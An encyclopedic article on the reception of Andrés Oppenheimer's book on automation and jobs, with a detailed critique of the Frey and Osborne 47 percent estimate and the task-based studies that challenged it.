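# Reception and Criticism of Andrés Oppenheimer's "The Robots Are Coming!"

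## What the book argues and who read it

*The Robots Are Coming! The Future of Jobs in the Age of Automation* is a book by the journalist Andrés Oppenheimer about how robots and artificial intelligence will affect paid work. It came out in Spanish in 2018, as *¡Sálvese quien pueda!*, and in English in April 2019. Oppenheimer warns that machines threaten jobs in almost every field, including medicine and law, and that many people will lose out. But he ends by predicting that technology will make the world better.

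Oppenheimer was born in Buenos Aires and moved to the United States in 1976. He writes a syndicated foreign affairs column for the Miami Herald and hosts *Oppenheimer Presenta* on CNN en Español. He shared the 1987 Pulitzer Prize with the Miami Herald team that uncovered the Iran-Contra scandal. His graduate training is in journalism, not economics, and he based the book on travel and interviews.

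### The argument

The book starts from a 2013 study by University of Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. In the prologue to *The Robots Are Coming!*, Oppenheimer (2019) writes that he has not been able to stop thinking about the future of work since. He accepts that technology has killed jobs ever since the Industrial Revolution and that people have so far always created more than they lost. He doubts whether they can keep doing so at the present pace.

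He first supports that doubt by comparing companies. Kodak employed 140,000 people, while Instagram, which he blames for Kodak's bankruptcy, had 13. Blockbuster employed 60,000, and Netflix had 30 when it started shipping films to people's homes. General Motors has shrunk from some 618,000 workers to 202,000 and now competes with Tesla and Google in self-driving cars. Comparing one firm with another leaves out any jobs the new technology created elsewhere, so these figures cannot show how the total number of jobs changes.

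Oppenheimer also argues that automation has moved from manual work into offices. "Virtually no profession is safe," he writes, and he counts journalism, his own, among the most threatened, since the Washington Post was already publishing election stories written by software. He cites Mark Zuckerberg, who told Harvard's graduates in 2017 that their generation would face tens of millions of jobs lost to automation, and Bill Gates, who predicted in 2014 that demand for many skills would be "substantially lower" in twenty years. Oppenheimer expects technological unemployment (people out of work because machines replace them faster than new jobs appear) to be among the world's most pressing problems in the coming decades. He warns against taking comfort in the low US unemployment of 2018, because the damage may show up as falling wages instead.

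Oppenheimer also argues that Donald Trump won the 2016 election partly by blaming undocumented immigrants for job losses that automation had caused, although the number of such immigrants had been falling since the 2008 financial crisis. Without a solution to these job losses, he expects a more tumultuous world.

To find out what might be done, he repeated the method of his 2014 book *Innovate or Die!*, visiting centres of innovation, interviewing well-known figures in business and technology, and then drawing his own conclusions. He began at Oxford with Frey and Osborne and went on to Silicon Valley, New York, Japan, South Korea, Israel and several countries in Europe and Latin America. In the prologue, Oppenheimer first describes the 47 percent as jobs "at risk" and a few paragraphs later as jobs that "will disappear", a much stronger statement, and the difference matters for the book's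 later reception.

Most of the book goes profession by profession. An opening chapter asks whether a jobless world is coming, and the following chapters have similar titles, such as "They're Coming for Bankers!" Elevate Society's summary lists these chapters but omits the one on lawyers. A NetGalley review of an advance copy gives the full order: journalists, restaurant and shop workers, bankers, lawyers (together with accountants and insurance agents), doctors, teachers, factory and transport workers, and entertainers. The last chapter covers the jobs of the future and is followed by an epilogue.

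The threat to jobs varies considerably from chapter to chapter. Cashiers, travel agents and real estate brokers have the jobs most at risk, with a 97 percent chance of disappearing, according to Spirituality & Practice's *The Robots Are Coming*. For banking, Ariel Cipolla's *“Sálvese quien pueda”, the book about the future of work* highlights Betterment, an all-digital financial firm whose algorithms do what employees used to do. The chapter on lawyers is milder. It includes Ross, a legal research program at the US firm BakerHostetler. SoBrief's summary of *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* reproduces a passage in which the firm's chief information officer says Ross supplements its attorneys rather than replacing them.

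Oppenheimer expects teachers to keep their jobs, but software will deliver the lessons while teachers motivate pupils and encourage curiosity and persistence. He predicts that universities will sell lifelong education instead of a one-time degree. Rafael Reif, then president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told him that students would pay to stay "constantly connected" to their university. The chapter on entertainers is one of the more hopeful, even though actors face competition from digital doubles. If machines do more of the work, people will have more free time, and the head of the Latin Recording Academy expected the number of musicians to rise significantly.

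Another NetGalley reader states the rule of thumb behind these cases, that the harder a job is to describe, the harder it is for a robot to take over. Robots take over routine work first, and less skilled workers are the most exposed.

Oppenheimer then contrasts techno-optimists, who expect technology to create more jobs than it destroys, with techno-pessimists, who expect the reverse. (His publisher, Penguin Random House, calls the second group "techno-negativists".) He places himself between them as a "cautious optimist" who expects drastic changes to work but not mass unemployment. According to Inside Higher Ed, a news site for universities, he concludes that automation will eliminate many jobs in the short run and leave many of those workers worse off, but will benefit most people in the long run by raising productivity and making society richer. Publishers Weekly's review quotes his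 closing forecast that the "world will continue getting better" despite some "turbulent times".

This ending is more optimistic than the prologue, where Oppenheimer writes that "there is no guarantee" that new industries will again produce more jobs than they erase. The two statements are consistent only if the long-run gain comes from greater wealth or from new kinds of work that nobody can yet promise. Reviewers pressed him on this point.

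Oppenheimer advises individuals to keep learning. Blinkist's *The Robots Are Coming! Book Summary* treats this as the book's main recommendation, and Cipolla adds creativity, which Oppenheimer thinks machines cannot take from people. According to Cipolla, Oppenheimer favours programming, teaching and making content. The book's final chapter adds healthcare assistants, data analysts, digital security staff and people who maintain robots. For governments, SoBrief lists retraining programmes, balanced regulation of technology and a discussion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Because SoBrief's summary is machine-made, it is a poor guide to how firmly Oppenheimer recommends each measure, though a fair one to the topics he raises.

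### Editions and titles

| Edition | Publisher or readers | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Mexico | Penguin Random House Grupo Editorial | 2018 | 358 pages |
| Spanish audiobook | Read by Oppenheimer and Noé Velázquez | 10 October 2018 | 13 hours 12 minutes |
| Spanish, United States | Vintage Español | 30 October 2018 | 448 pages |
| English, translated by Ezra E. Fitz | Vintage Books | 30 April 2019 | 352 pages |
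| English audiobook | Read by Henry Leyva | 30 April 2019 | 12 hours 45 minutes |

Readers had the Mexican edition by 22 September 2018, the date of the earliest Goodreads review on AudiobooksNow's page for *The Robots Are Coming!*. Bookdelivery's record for *Sálvese quien pueda!* dates the same edition to 2014, which must be a mistake, because the prologue quotes Zuckerberg's 2017 speech. Bookswagon lists the Vintage Español edition, for Spanish readers in the United States, under both titles, as *¡Sálvese quien pueda! / The Robots Are Coming!*. The English version followed six months later at $16.95, according to Penguin Random House's page for *The Robots Are Coming!*.

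It is unclear whether the book exists in any other language. The profile *Andrés Oppenheimer* from HiCue Speakers, an agency that offers him for talks, lists Portuguese, Chinese, Korean and Japanese as languages for his books but doesn't specify which books.

The Spanish and English titles set different expectations. *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* is the cry of people abandoning a sinking ship. Audible translates it as "Every Man for Himself!", though a more literal translation is "save yourself if you can". The phrase presupposes a disaster and leaves each person to find a way out, which suits a book with so much career advice. The English title names the threat and sounds like a film poster, and its exclamation mark could be read as a joke.

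The publishers' descriptions differ more than the titles do. The description of the Spanish audiobook, which buyers in Latin America saw, opens with the claim that 47 percent of jobs "será reemplazado" (will be replaced) by robots or intelligent computers. It then lists occupations, from lawyers to waiters, with the warning "tiemblen o prepárense" (tremble or get ready). BlinkLearning's listing of *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* shows the same text for the Spanish e-book. For the US market, Penguin Random House wrote in both languages that 47 percent of jobs were at risk, not that they would be replaced, and it emphasized the "cautious optimist".

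### Sales and readers

HiCue Speakers' profile describes the book as the No. 1 nonfiction bestseller in Mexico, Argentina and several other countries. The biography on the Vintage Español edition makes the same claim in Spanish, in nearly the same words, so the two almost certainly share a source and do not corroborate each other. Neither names a bestseller list, a week or the number of copies sold. No sales figure for the book is public in any language.

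Bestseller lists from that autumn do little to test the claim. Publishers Weekly's *Historical Fiction Is Hot in Europe* (2018) gives Spain's top three nonfiction titles for October 2018 as Nacho Carretero's *Fariña* and two books by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Oppenheimer is absent, but he could have been fourth, and Spain is not one of the countries the biography names. America Reads Spanish's *Get to know this week's List for the week 38th* (2018) gives the top five Spanish-language books in the United States for the week ending 23 September 2018, as tracked by the market research firm NPD BookScan. They are children's books, a health guide, a dictionary and a Bible. The US edition of Oppenheimer's book went on sale five weeks after that.

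The claim that *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* was No. 1 in these countries is plausible, but more modest than it sounds to someone used to the US market. América TeVé's *Los 10 libros más vendidos*, a round-up from about 2016, took its entire Argentine ranking from one bookshop chain, Cúspide. In 2021, La Nación's *Furor por "Primer tiempo"* put the average print run of a book in Argentina at no more than 2,000 copies, and at up to 10,000 for a bestselling author. The newspaper gave these numbers to show how unusual it was for the former president Mauricio Macri's memoir to sell more than 70,000 copies. A book could thus top an Argentine list for a week on sales of a few thousand.

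Audiobook ratings give better evidence of where the readers were. In December 2025 the Spanish recording had 730 ratings on Audible and the English one had 36. The Spanish recording had been on sale for only six months longer, which cannot explain a ratio of twenty to one. Oppenheimer's next most rated audiobook, *¡Crear o morir!*, had 58 ratings. Part of that gap is because his other audiobooks came out between 2021 and 2024 and had less time to collect ratings.

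Readers who rated the book mostly liked it. In January 2026, SoBrief listed an average of 4.21 out of 5 from about 2,400 ratings on Goodreads and Amazon. The number of ratings does not show how many people bought the book, since most buyers never rate anything. People who choose a book by a columnist they already follow are also likely to rate it generously, and an average score does not show whether the forecasts are sound. Blinkist's average of 4.4, from 153 ratings, is for a 30-minute summary rather than the book itself.

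A few of the written reviews are more informative than the scores. Of the five Goodreads reviews on AudiobooksNow, three are in Spanish, and two of those open with the Oxford study. One, by a reader named Raymundo in January 2019, gives the same version of the study as the Spanish blurb, saying the researchers forecast that 47 percent of jobs "habrán sido sustituidos" (will have been replaced) within twenty years.

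Oppenheimer's place in the Latin American press helps to explain this readership. His weekly column appears in more than 60 newspapers, according to HiCue Speakers and his own website's page for *Saving the Americas* (2014), or more than 50, according to the biography on the Vintage Español edition. The papers include La Nación in Argentina, Reforma in Mexico, El Mercurio in Chile and El Comercio in Peru. He also has a programme on CNN en Español, and the Panamanian bookseller El Lector says on its page for *Every man for himself* that he is a commentator on Mexico's Radio Imagen. None of these sources gives audience figures, but national dailies carry his column in both Mexico and Argentina, the two countries named in the bestseller claim.

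In the United States, Oppenheimer had no comparable English-language platform beyond the Miami Herald, though he gave a long talk about the book on the public affairs channel C-SPAN. One English-language reviewer on Goodreads, writing in June 2020, had found a signed paperback by chance in a South Florida bookshop.

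## What reviewers said about its reporting and its optimism

Most of the book's readers were Latin American, but most of the independent criticism of it is in English. American reviewers generally liked Oppenheimer's reporting but disagreed about how far to trust it. Two also thought he gave readers too little reason to share his optimism.

### The American reviews

The harshest of the reviews appeared in Publishers Weekly, the US book trade magazine, on 1 October 2018, seven months before the English edition went on sale. The reviewer called the book a "breezy, superficial survey" of automation, and "readable but less than essential" when so many others already covered the subject.

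Oppenheimer writes about drivers, but one complaint was that he plays down the social upheaval that would follow if a whole profession, such as truck driving, disappeared at once and its members had no obvious work to move to.

The reviewer also noticed that Oppenheimer praises massive open online courses, the cheap or free university courses that anyone can join, without mentioning that many who enrol never finish. This weakens his argument that the boom in online courses is a sign of crisis in the traditional university, because enrolments are poor evidence of that if most students soon drop out.

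The review then criticizes the book's sweeping statements and sloppy facts. Oppenheimer writes that many Asian countries have a "family culture of education" that many Western nations lack. His travels for the book took him to Japan and South Korea, which is a narrow base for a claim about a continent. He also writes that the makers of the Star Wars film *Rogue One* had to recreate Carrie Fisher digitally because she had died, but she died in late December 2016, after the film had opened. Peter Cushing, who also appears in the film and died in 1994, would have been a correct example. None of the book's forecasts depends on this mistake, but readers who notice it have reason to worry about figures that are harder to check.

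The Spanish edition has a more serious slip, which no reviewer seems to have caught. Oppenheimer describes *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, by the economists Maarten Goos and Alan Manning, as a book warning that most workers with a mid-level education would end up unemployed. It is a research paper, and it found that well-paid and badly paid jobs in Britain had both become more common since the 1970s, while those in between had become rarer. That need not mean unemployment, because workers can move into better-paid or worse-paid jobs.

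Kirkus Reviews, which reviews books for libraries and bookshops, was much warmer. Its reviewer called the English edition "a keen assessment" of the future of work and thought that Oppenheimer "expertly gauges the pros and cons". The reviewer credited him with presenting both sides of the argument about jobs and enjoyed the comic episodes that relieve the "feverish conjecture". But the reviewer repeated, as a finding, the Oxford estimate that half of all jobs could vanish in two decades, and did not ask how the researchers reached it. The Publishers Weekly review did not discuss the estimate, although it is the book's starting point.

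The longest of the three reviews, in the New York Journal of Books, also covers the English edition and is the most evenly divided. The reviewer found the diagnosis credible, the interviews informative and the book as a whole "a diverting and sobering example of solid reportage" that could serve as a handbook for people who need to reinvent themselves. The reviewer also teases Oppenheimer for mentioning Zumba trainers several times, for no very clear reason, as a growing profession. The serious objections are to the last part of the book and to how few workers Oppenheimer interviewed.

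The website Big Think noted that the book's time frames and statistics shift with whomever Oppenheimer is interviewing. The problem appears in the first chapter, even before the interviews start. Within a few paragraphs, he gives the Oxford estimate for the next 15 or 20 years, a warning from the consultancy McKinsey that up to 140 million office workers and professionals could lose their work by 2025, a forecast that automation would eliminate 9 percent of US jobs in 2018 alone, and a headline about 73 million American jobs by 2030. Listing these forecasts together makes them seem to agree, but readers cannot add them up or use one to check another because they cover different places and periods and do not all count the same thing.

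Oppenheimer promised in the prologue to draw his own conclusions, which would mean telling readers whose numbers he believes. Without that promise, he could fairly answer that experts disagree and that a reporter's job is to pass on what they say.

### Latin American criticism

Independent criticism in Spanish is scarce. Apart from readers' comments on bookselling sites, the clearest example is Robot Explorers' *Robotic automation and employment*, an unsigned blog post from September 2018. The writer mentions "our country" without naming it and seems to work in science and technology somewhere in Latin America.

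The blogger, who had admired Oppenheimer's previous work, was mildly disappointed. In the blogger's view, his earlier books on innovation and education had been revealing and had started a wide discussion among officials, businesspeople and teachers, but this one offered little new to people who already followed automation. The blogger still found it pleasant to read and thought it could be a useful guide for others. This assessment is close to that of Publishers Weekly.

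The post also repeats the book's comparisons of company workforces, including AT&T's 758,000 workers at its height and Google's 55,000. It leaves out the objection about jobs created elsewhere, though Oppenheimer reports that objection in his first chapter. Readers can easily remember vivid figures like these without the objections, and Oppenheimer bears some responsibility for that because he opens the book with them.

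La Nación, the Argentine news site Infobae, the Mexican magazine Letras Libres and academic journals do not appear to have reviewed the book. The apparent lack of reviews is not evidence of approval. Old reviews often drop out of search engines, and critics may have discussed the book on radio or television. La Nación and other leading papers also carry Oppenheimer's column, which may have mattered because a newspaper has little to gain from a harsh review of its own columnist.

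Other coverage of the book for the region included Americas Quarterly's *Is Latin America Ready for the Robot Revolution?*, a friendly feature built around an interview. It calls the book's pages "engaging" and raises no objections. It is mainly useful for Oppenheimer's explanation of why he thinks Mexico and its neighbours will suffer more from automation than some richer countries. Mexico had 36 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers, against 97 in China, and the cost of a robot had fallen from 5.3 years of a worker's salary in 2010 to 1.5 years in 2016. He took this to mean that the region was falling behind while robots were becoming irresistible to employers. The American reviewers hardly mentioned this argument, although it was the one that most concerned his main audience.

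Cipolla's article for LatinAmerican Post, written during the pandemic, is presented as a review but mostly summarizes the book. Cipolla's additions go further than the evidence. Cipolla mentions a report that Amazon was interested in Zoox, a start-up developing autonomous vehicles, and concludes that driverless transport is "more than a possibility" and is a certainty.

The education ministry of the State of Mexico produced a ten-page summary of the book, and the summary's introduction singles out the chapter on teachers. Officials evidently thought the book worth the attention of people who work in schools, but they didn't necessarily agree with it, since the only opinion in the summary is that the change seems unstoppable.

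### Whom Oppenheimer interviewed

Oppenheimer's choice of interviewees matters if the numbers change with the interviewee. The endnotes to the Spanish edition record interviews with about 45 people, and he quotes others, such as the futurist José Luis Cordeiro, without a note. Most are executives, consultants, researchers, university leaders or futurists.

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Futurists | José Luis Cordeiro and Daniel Kraft, both connected with Singularity University |
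| Executives | Dara Khosrowshahi of Uber; Andy Rifkin of the robot maker Hanson Robotics; Jeremy Gilbert of the Washington Post |
| Academics | Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford; Moshe Shoham of the Technion in Israel; Rafael Reif of MIT |
| Sceptics | Martin Ford, author of *Rise of the Robots*; Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI |
| Workers' representatives | Bethany Khan, spokeswoman for the Las Vegas culinary workers' union |

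Singularity University features prominently in the book. Despite its name, it is a Silicon Valley company that runs courses and conferences on new technology, so it benefits commercially from the idea that change is coming fast. Its co-founder, Peter Diamandis, appears in nine endnotes. Oppenheimer attended one of its executive conferences in May 2017 and also uses articles from its news site about burger-making robots and basic income.

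Several of Oppenheimer's interviewees were describing things they made or sold. Shoham described a robot the size of a grain of rice that he was developing to clean arteries. Rifkin showed him Professor Einstein, a small talking robot tutor from Rifkin's own company. At Google, a virtual reality demonstration convinced him that headsets would improve learning at least as much as robots would. But the people giving a demonstration choose what the visitor sees, and even a good demonstration cannot show whether children learn more over a school year. Oppenheimer reasons about driverless cars in much the same way. He writes that he needed no great investigation to conclude that they would be on the streets very soon, because he had already seen them in pilot programmes in Mountain View and Miami.

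The book includes few interviews with workers. The New York Journal of Books reviewer thought that Oppenheimer's tone showed he cared about people losing their livelihoods, "yet few workers show up as interview subjects here". Americas Quarterly, by contrast, describes the book as full of encounters with robots and with workers who face losing their jobs to them. The endnotes support the first reviewer, since they include lawyers, the actor Richard Gere and a union spokeswoman, but no one identifiable as a driver, cashier or factory worker whom a machine had replaced.

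The best-drawn worker in the book is Irma, who collected parking fees at an office building in central Miami until a machine replaced her from one day to the next. She and Oppenheimer would talk briefly as he drove out, and she would make sly remarks about his guests or his ties. He writes about her with affection, and her disappearance opens his chapter on the jobs of the future. But in the ministry's summary of that chapter, the story ends with her replacement. A book about displaced workers would ideally report what Irma did next.

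In Oppenheimer's defence, he gives real space to people who fear a jobless world, especially Martin Ford, and describes Frey as sceptical of Silicon Valley's technological optimism. He also cites an International Monetary Fund working paper titled "Should we fear the robot revolution? The correct answer is yes". He questions companies' claims that automation leads them to hire more people, asking in the prologue whether they are "feeding us fairy tales and half-truths".

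His handling of Ford is less neutral. When Ford made the pessimistic case, Oppenheimer asked why it should be bad for machines to take over routine and repetitive work, which he called the question any techno-optimist would ask. He reminded Ford that poverty had fallen while technology accelerated, and that people were working fewer hours than they used to. These are fair challenges, and interviewers often argue the other side, but Oppenheimer's own conclusion rests on the same arguments.

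Oppenheimer is most convincing when he describes technology failing. Kirkus mentioned a mysterious mishap with his Alexa, a driverless car ride that went from "boring to excruciating", and a television interview in which Professor Einstein kept malfunctioning. The reviewer also noted that automation in Japan's sushi restaurants and robot-run hotel was only somewhat successful. A writer who wanted to sell the technology would have cut these scenes. However, some of the bad news is easy to miss. Oppenheimer visited Eatsa in San Francisco as an early example of an automated restaurant in the United States. He reports in an endnote that the company closed five of its seven US branches in 2017 and admitted that it had expanded too quickly.

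Most of the endorsements on Penguin Random House's page come from people who were also sources for the book: Frey, Diamandis, Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa. Wadhwa calls it "by far the best book on the topic". Frey calls it an essential guide and adds that "everyone should read it". Publishers routinely ask people friendly to a book's author for such quotations, so the practice is not improper. But Frey co-wrote the study that gives the book its premise, so his praise is not an independent check on how Oppenheimer used it.

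The other two endorsers, who do not appear in the endnotes, took opposite lessons from the book. The urban theorist Richard Florida read it as a warning that professionals such as lawyers and doctors need to prepare. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, welcomed Oppenheimer to the "AI Optimists Club" and wrote that the book explains why people shouldn't panic. For the Spanish edition, the publisher used a smaller selection of praise, from Frey, Kirkus and a Le Monde line about Oppenheimer's journalism in general. It quoted no Latin American reviewers. The translation of Kirkus's "keen assessment" as "una precisa evaluación" (a precise assessment) makes the compliment stronger, because the book is full of forecasts.

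### The dispute over the hopeful ending

The disagreement about optimism concerns the closing pages, titled "Eventually, Automation Will Make the World a Better Place". The New York Journal of Books reviewer pointed out how far they depart from the earlier pages. By then, Oppenheimer has accepted that automation is likely to bring mass unemployment or underemployment in the short term, along with greater inequality, social strife and perhaps violence. He then assures readers that the world is getting better, that society will correct the excesses of the big technology companies within a few decades, and that people will live better and have more leisure.

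The reviewer found little evidence for any of this and called the predictions "quasi-mystical resolutions" to problems close to mass upheaval. The reviewer also had a moral objection. Many of the people losing their livelihoods are already poor or marginalized, and telling them that things will work out in the end seemed to the reviewer like the old promise of "pie in the sky" to workers. Publishers Weekly similarly wrote that Oppenheimer "glosses over reasons to doubt that optimism".

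The charge that the ending has little evidence is slightly unfair, because Oppenheimer cites long-run figures on life expectancy, child mortality, economic growth, education and democracy from the website Our World in Data, together with books by Yuval Noah Harari and Steven Pinker. These figures are good evidence that life has improved greatly over the past two centuries. But they are averages over long periods, and they are little help in predicting whether a cashier who loses a job at fifty will find another. They also don't resolve the doubt Oppenheimer raised in his prologue, that this wave of technology may differ from earlier ones. The reviewer was therefore right that the conclusion lacks support.

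The reviewer then conceded that this criticism might hold the book to an impossible standard, since nobody else seemed to have an answer either. That excuses Oppenheimer for having no solution, but it is a weaker excuse for predicting a happy outcome. He could have described the dangers and the possible responses and stopped there, as the reviewer would have preferred.

According to the ministry's summary, Oppenheimer expects countries to struggle with technological unemployment for some years and then overcome it, either by supporting people who cannot find work or by educating everyone well enough to get a decent job. People would work fewer hours at less tedious tasks and would rediscover conversation, reading and good music. He also borrows Cordeiro's suggestion that some of them may become gardeners on Mars. Apart from the suggestion about Mars, this is a reasonable account of what success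 would look like, but most of it depends on governments acting in time.

Oppenheimer was more confident about jobs when he spoke to Americas Quarterly than he had been in the prologue. "In the long term, I am a techno-optimist," he said, and he expected technology to keep creating more jobs than it destroyed. He was much less confident about governments. He said he could count on one hand the presidents who knew what he was talking about when he raised the subject, and that few in Latin America had a concrete plan. One exception was Iván Duque of Colombia, who hoped to create work in the cultural industries. Mauricio Macri of Argentina, by contrast, was reportedly pleased by news of a $20 million investment in a brewery until he learned that the plant would employ 22 people.

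## Where the 47 percent figure comes from and what it means

Most of Oppenheimer's readers learned of the 47 percent figure second-hand. It comes from *The Future of Employment*, a September 2013 working paper in which Frey and Osborne estimated how many existing US jobs computers and robots could technically do. They asked experts about a small number of occupations and used a statistical model to extend the answers to the rest. They did not survey employers or count jobs already lost to automation.

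### How Frey and Osborne reached the figure

They began with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. After merging some categories and leaving out those without data, they were left with 702 occupations, which covered 138 million jobs, or 97 percent of US employment.

They then worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing only the ones they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if the group thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. These 70 labels are the study's only direct judgements about whether machines could do a particular job.

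To extend the labels, Frey and Osborne identified three "bottlenecks" that make a job hard to automate: handling objects in awkward surroundings, creativity, and social intelligence. They measured these with nine O*NET ratings. Originality and knowledge of fine arts represent creativity, while negotiation and persuasion are among the four ratings for social intelligence. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb counts as low and open-heart surgery as high.

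The statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, learns from the 70 labelled occupations which combinations of ratings go with a 1 and which with a 0. It gives every occupation a score, f, and converts this into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e<sup>−f</sup>), so a score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a score of 2 gives about 0.88. Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It achieved 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This is a good result, but it only measures agreement with the researchers' own labels. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether an occupation is truly automatable until someone automates it.

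The model's classification could also replace the experts' own. The experts had labelled waiters as safe from automation, but the model classified them as at risk. Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work* that the opening of Eatsa, the automated restaurant chain that Oppenheimer visited, had proved the model right. But most of Eatsa's US branches had closed by the time they wrote this, so the chain is better evidence that a job can be technically possible to automate even when the business that automates it struggles.

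Finally, Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7 and low-risk if it was below 0.3, then added up the workers in each group. High-risk occupations accounted for 47 percent of US employment, or about 65 million jobs, medium-risk occupations for 19 percent, and low-risk occupations for 33 percent. The 47 percent includes every worker in an occupation rated 0.71 but none in an occupation rated 0.69.

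Most of the high-risk jobs were in transport, office support, factories, sales and services. Most jobs in management, finance, education, healthcare, the arts and the media were low-risk. Paralegals were high-risk, but lawyers were not. *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne's 2024 reappraisal, lists journalists among the jobs they had rated low-risk.

Oppenheimer claims that hardly any profession is safe. He may be right, but the Oxford figure does not support this claim, because Frey and Osborne thought most professional work was fairly safe.

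### Timing, job losses and the publicity

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They added that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Employers might not buy the machines if labour is cheap, and laws or protests might slow them down. Technological progress is also hard to predict, and they cite the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who claimed in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

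Frey and Osborne looked only at jobs that existed in 2010 and did not estimate how many new ones would appear. So even if the 47 percent figure were exactly right, no one could predict the unemployment rate from it.

| Text | What happens to the jobs | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's paper | "potentially automatable" | United States | Unspecified, "perhaps a decade or two" |
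| Oppenheimer's prologue, first sentence | "at risk of being replaced" | United States | Next 15 to 20 years |
| Oppenheimer's prologue, later | "will disappear" | Not stated | "In the near future" |
| English publicity | "at risk" of automation or obsolescence | Not stated | Next 20 years |
| Spanish publicity | "será reemplazado" (will be replaced) | Not stated | Next two decades |

The Spanish publicity presents a possibility as something that will happen. The wording is a little milder further on in the version on El Lector's page, which calls it "likely" that computers will replace almost half of jobs within two decades. That is still a forecast of replacement, which Frey and Osborne declined to make. It also omits the reference to the United States, so a reader in Mexico or Argentina would naturally take the figure to include their own country.

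Penguin Random House's English publicity is closer to the study, but the publisher also omits that the figure is for the United States and adds jobs made obsolete by "other technological changes", which the researchers did not estimate. Oppenheimer's first sentence is the most accurate of the popular versions, though he writes that the study "predicted" the figure.

Frey and Osborne are partly to blame for the confusion. Their paper also describes high-probability occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", which sounds like a forecast. In 2018 Osborne and Frey insisted that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and complained that people had read it as announcing an "employment apocalypse". Yet Frey, who endorsed Oppenheimer's book, told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". Their institute, the Oxford Martin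 School, has also written that they "predicted" the risk to almost half of jobs.

### The task-based objection

The best-known objection to the study is that machines usually take over tasks, not whole occupations. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn made this case in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), a working paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to US workers in PIAAC, an international survey that asks people what they do at work. They then estimated how the risk varied with each person's tasks and other characteristics, so two people in the same occupation could get different risk estimates.

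Using the same 70 percent cut-off, they found that only 9 percent of US workers were at high risk. The average for the 21 countries they studied was also 9 percent, with a range from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

Bookkeeping shows where the difference comes from. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeepers and related clerks a 98 percent probability of automation. But Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of them did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92 percent and the share working with neither was 4 percent.

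An invented example shows how the two methods can give such different totals. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers. Twenty-five only process invoices, and their jobs have a 0.90 probability of being automatable. The other 75 also advise clients, and the probability for their jobs is 0.66. The average is (25 × 0.90 + 75 × 0.66) / 100 = 0.72. An occupation-based estimate assigns this average to everyone and counts all 100 workers as high-risk, because 0.72 is above the 0.7 threshold. A task-based estimate uses each worker's own probability and counts only the 25 who just process invoices.

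Both methods give the same average risk in this example, so only the cut-off makes their totals differ. If the cut-off were 0.65, both would count all 100. The difference can also go the other way. If the average were slightly below 0.7, the occupation-based estimate would count nobody, while the task-based one would still count the invoice clerks. In practice the task-based totals are lower, because Frey and Osborne's model put most occupations near 0 or 1, while most individual results are closer to the middle.

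In *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) estimated that 14 percent of jobs in 32 OECD countries were above the 70 percent cut-off. They used more detailed occupations than earlier international studies and kept closer to the original bottlenecks. Their estimate amounts to more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Frey and Osborne's 47 percent amounts to about as many workers in the United States alone.

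But the 14 percent excludes another 32 percent of jobs that had a 50 to 70 percent risk of automation, enough to suggest large changes in how people do them. The median job had a 48 percent probability of automation.

Both of these rival estimates came out before the Spanish edition of Oppenheimer's book, yet 47 percent is the only estimate in his prologue. His first chapter includes other forecasts, but none of them tests the Oxford calculation. He could have given readers a much better idea of how uncertain the number is by adding a sentence saying that other researchers had used the same data and arrived at 9 or 14 percent.

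### How Frey and Osborne replied

Osborne and Frey answered both studies in April 2018. They pointed out that Arntz and colleagues had included workers' sex, education and income in their model. A woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi would therefore appear less likely to be replaced by a self-driving car than a man who had driven one for decades, although they do the same job. The criticism is fair because, while personal characteristics can indicate tasks the survey missed, they don't affect whether a machine can drive a taxi.

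The OECD study did not have this flaw, so Frey and Osborne criticized it on other grounds. They doubted that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to explain a gap between 47 and 14 percent, and said the OECD had published no data to show it. They also argued that their own model reproduced the expert labels better. A less certain model gives more middling probabilities, so fewer jobs pass the high-risk cut-off even if they are no safer. But a model can reproduce the labels well and still be wrong if the labels are wrong.

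Frey and Osborne's best argument is that employers redesign work to suit machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of them in rich countries still ended up with tractors. In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne add the case of lamplighters. A list of a lamplighter's tasks would have made the job look safe, but electric lighting made climbing lampposts unnecessary, so nobody had to build a robot to do it. Similarly, a bookkeeper's meetings with colleagues protect the job only if the employer still needs the meetings.

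The reappraisal also covers generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Frey and Osborne accept that machines can now do some of the creative and social work they considered safe from automation in 2013, especially work that people can do remotely. They still expect in-person relationships, truly original ideas and physical work in unpredictable places to be hard to automate. They give no updated version of the 47 percent figure.

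They also compared generative AI with Uber. Satellite navigation let people with little knowledge of a city drive for a living, and the hourly earnings of existing drivers fell by about 10 percent where Uber arrived. They likewise expected AI to help average writers and designers compete with better ones, lowering pay more than employment. Oppenheimer similarly warned that the damage might appear in wages.

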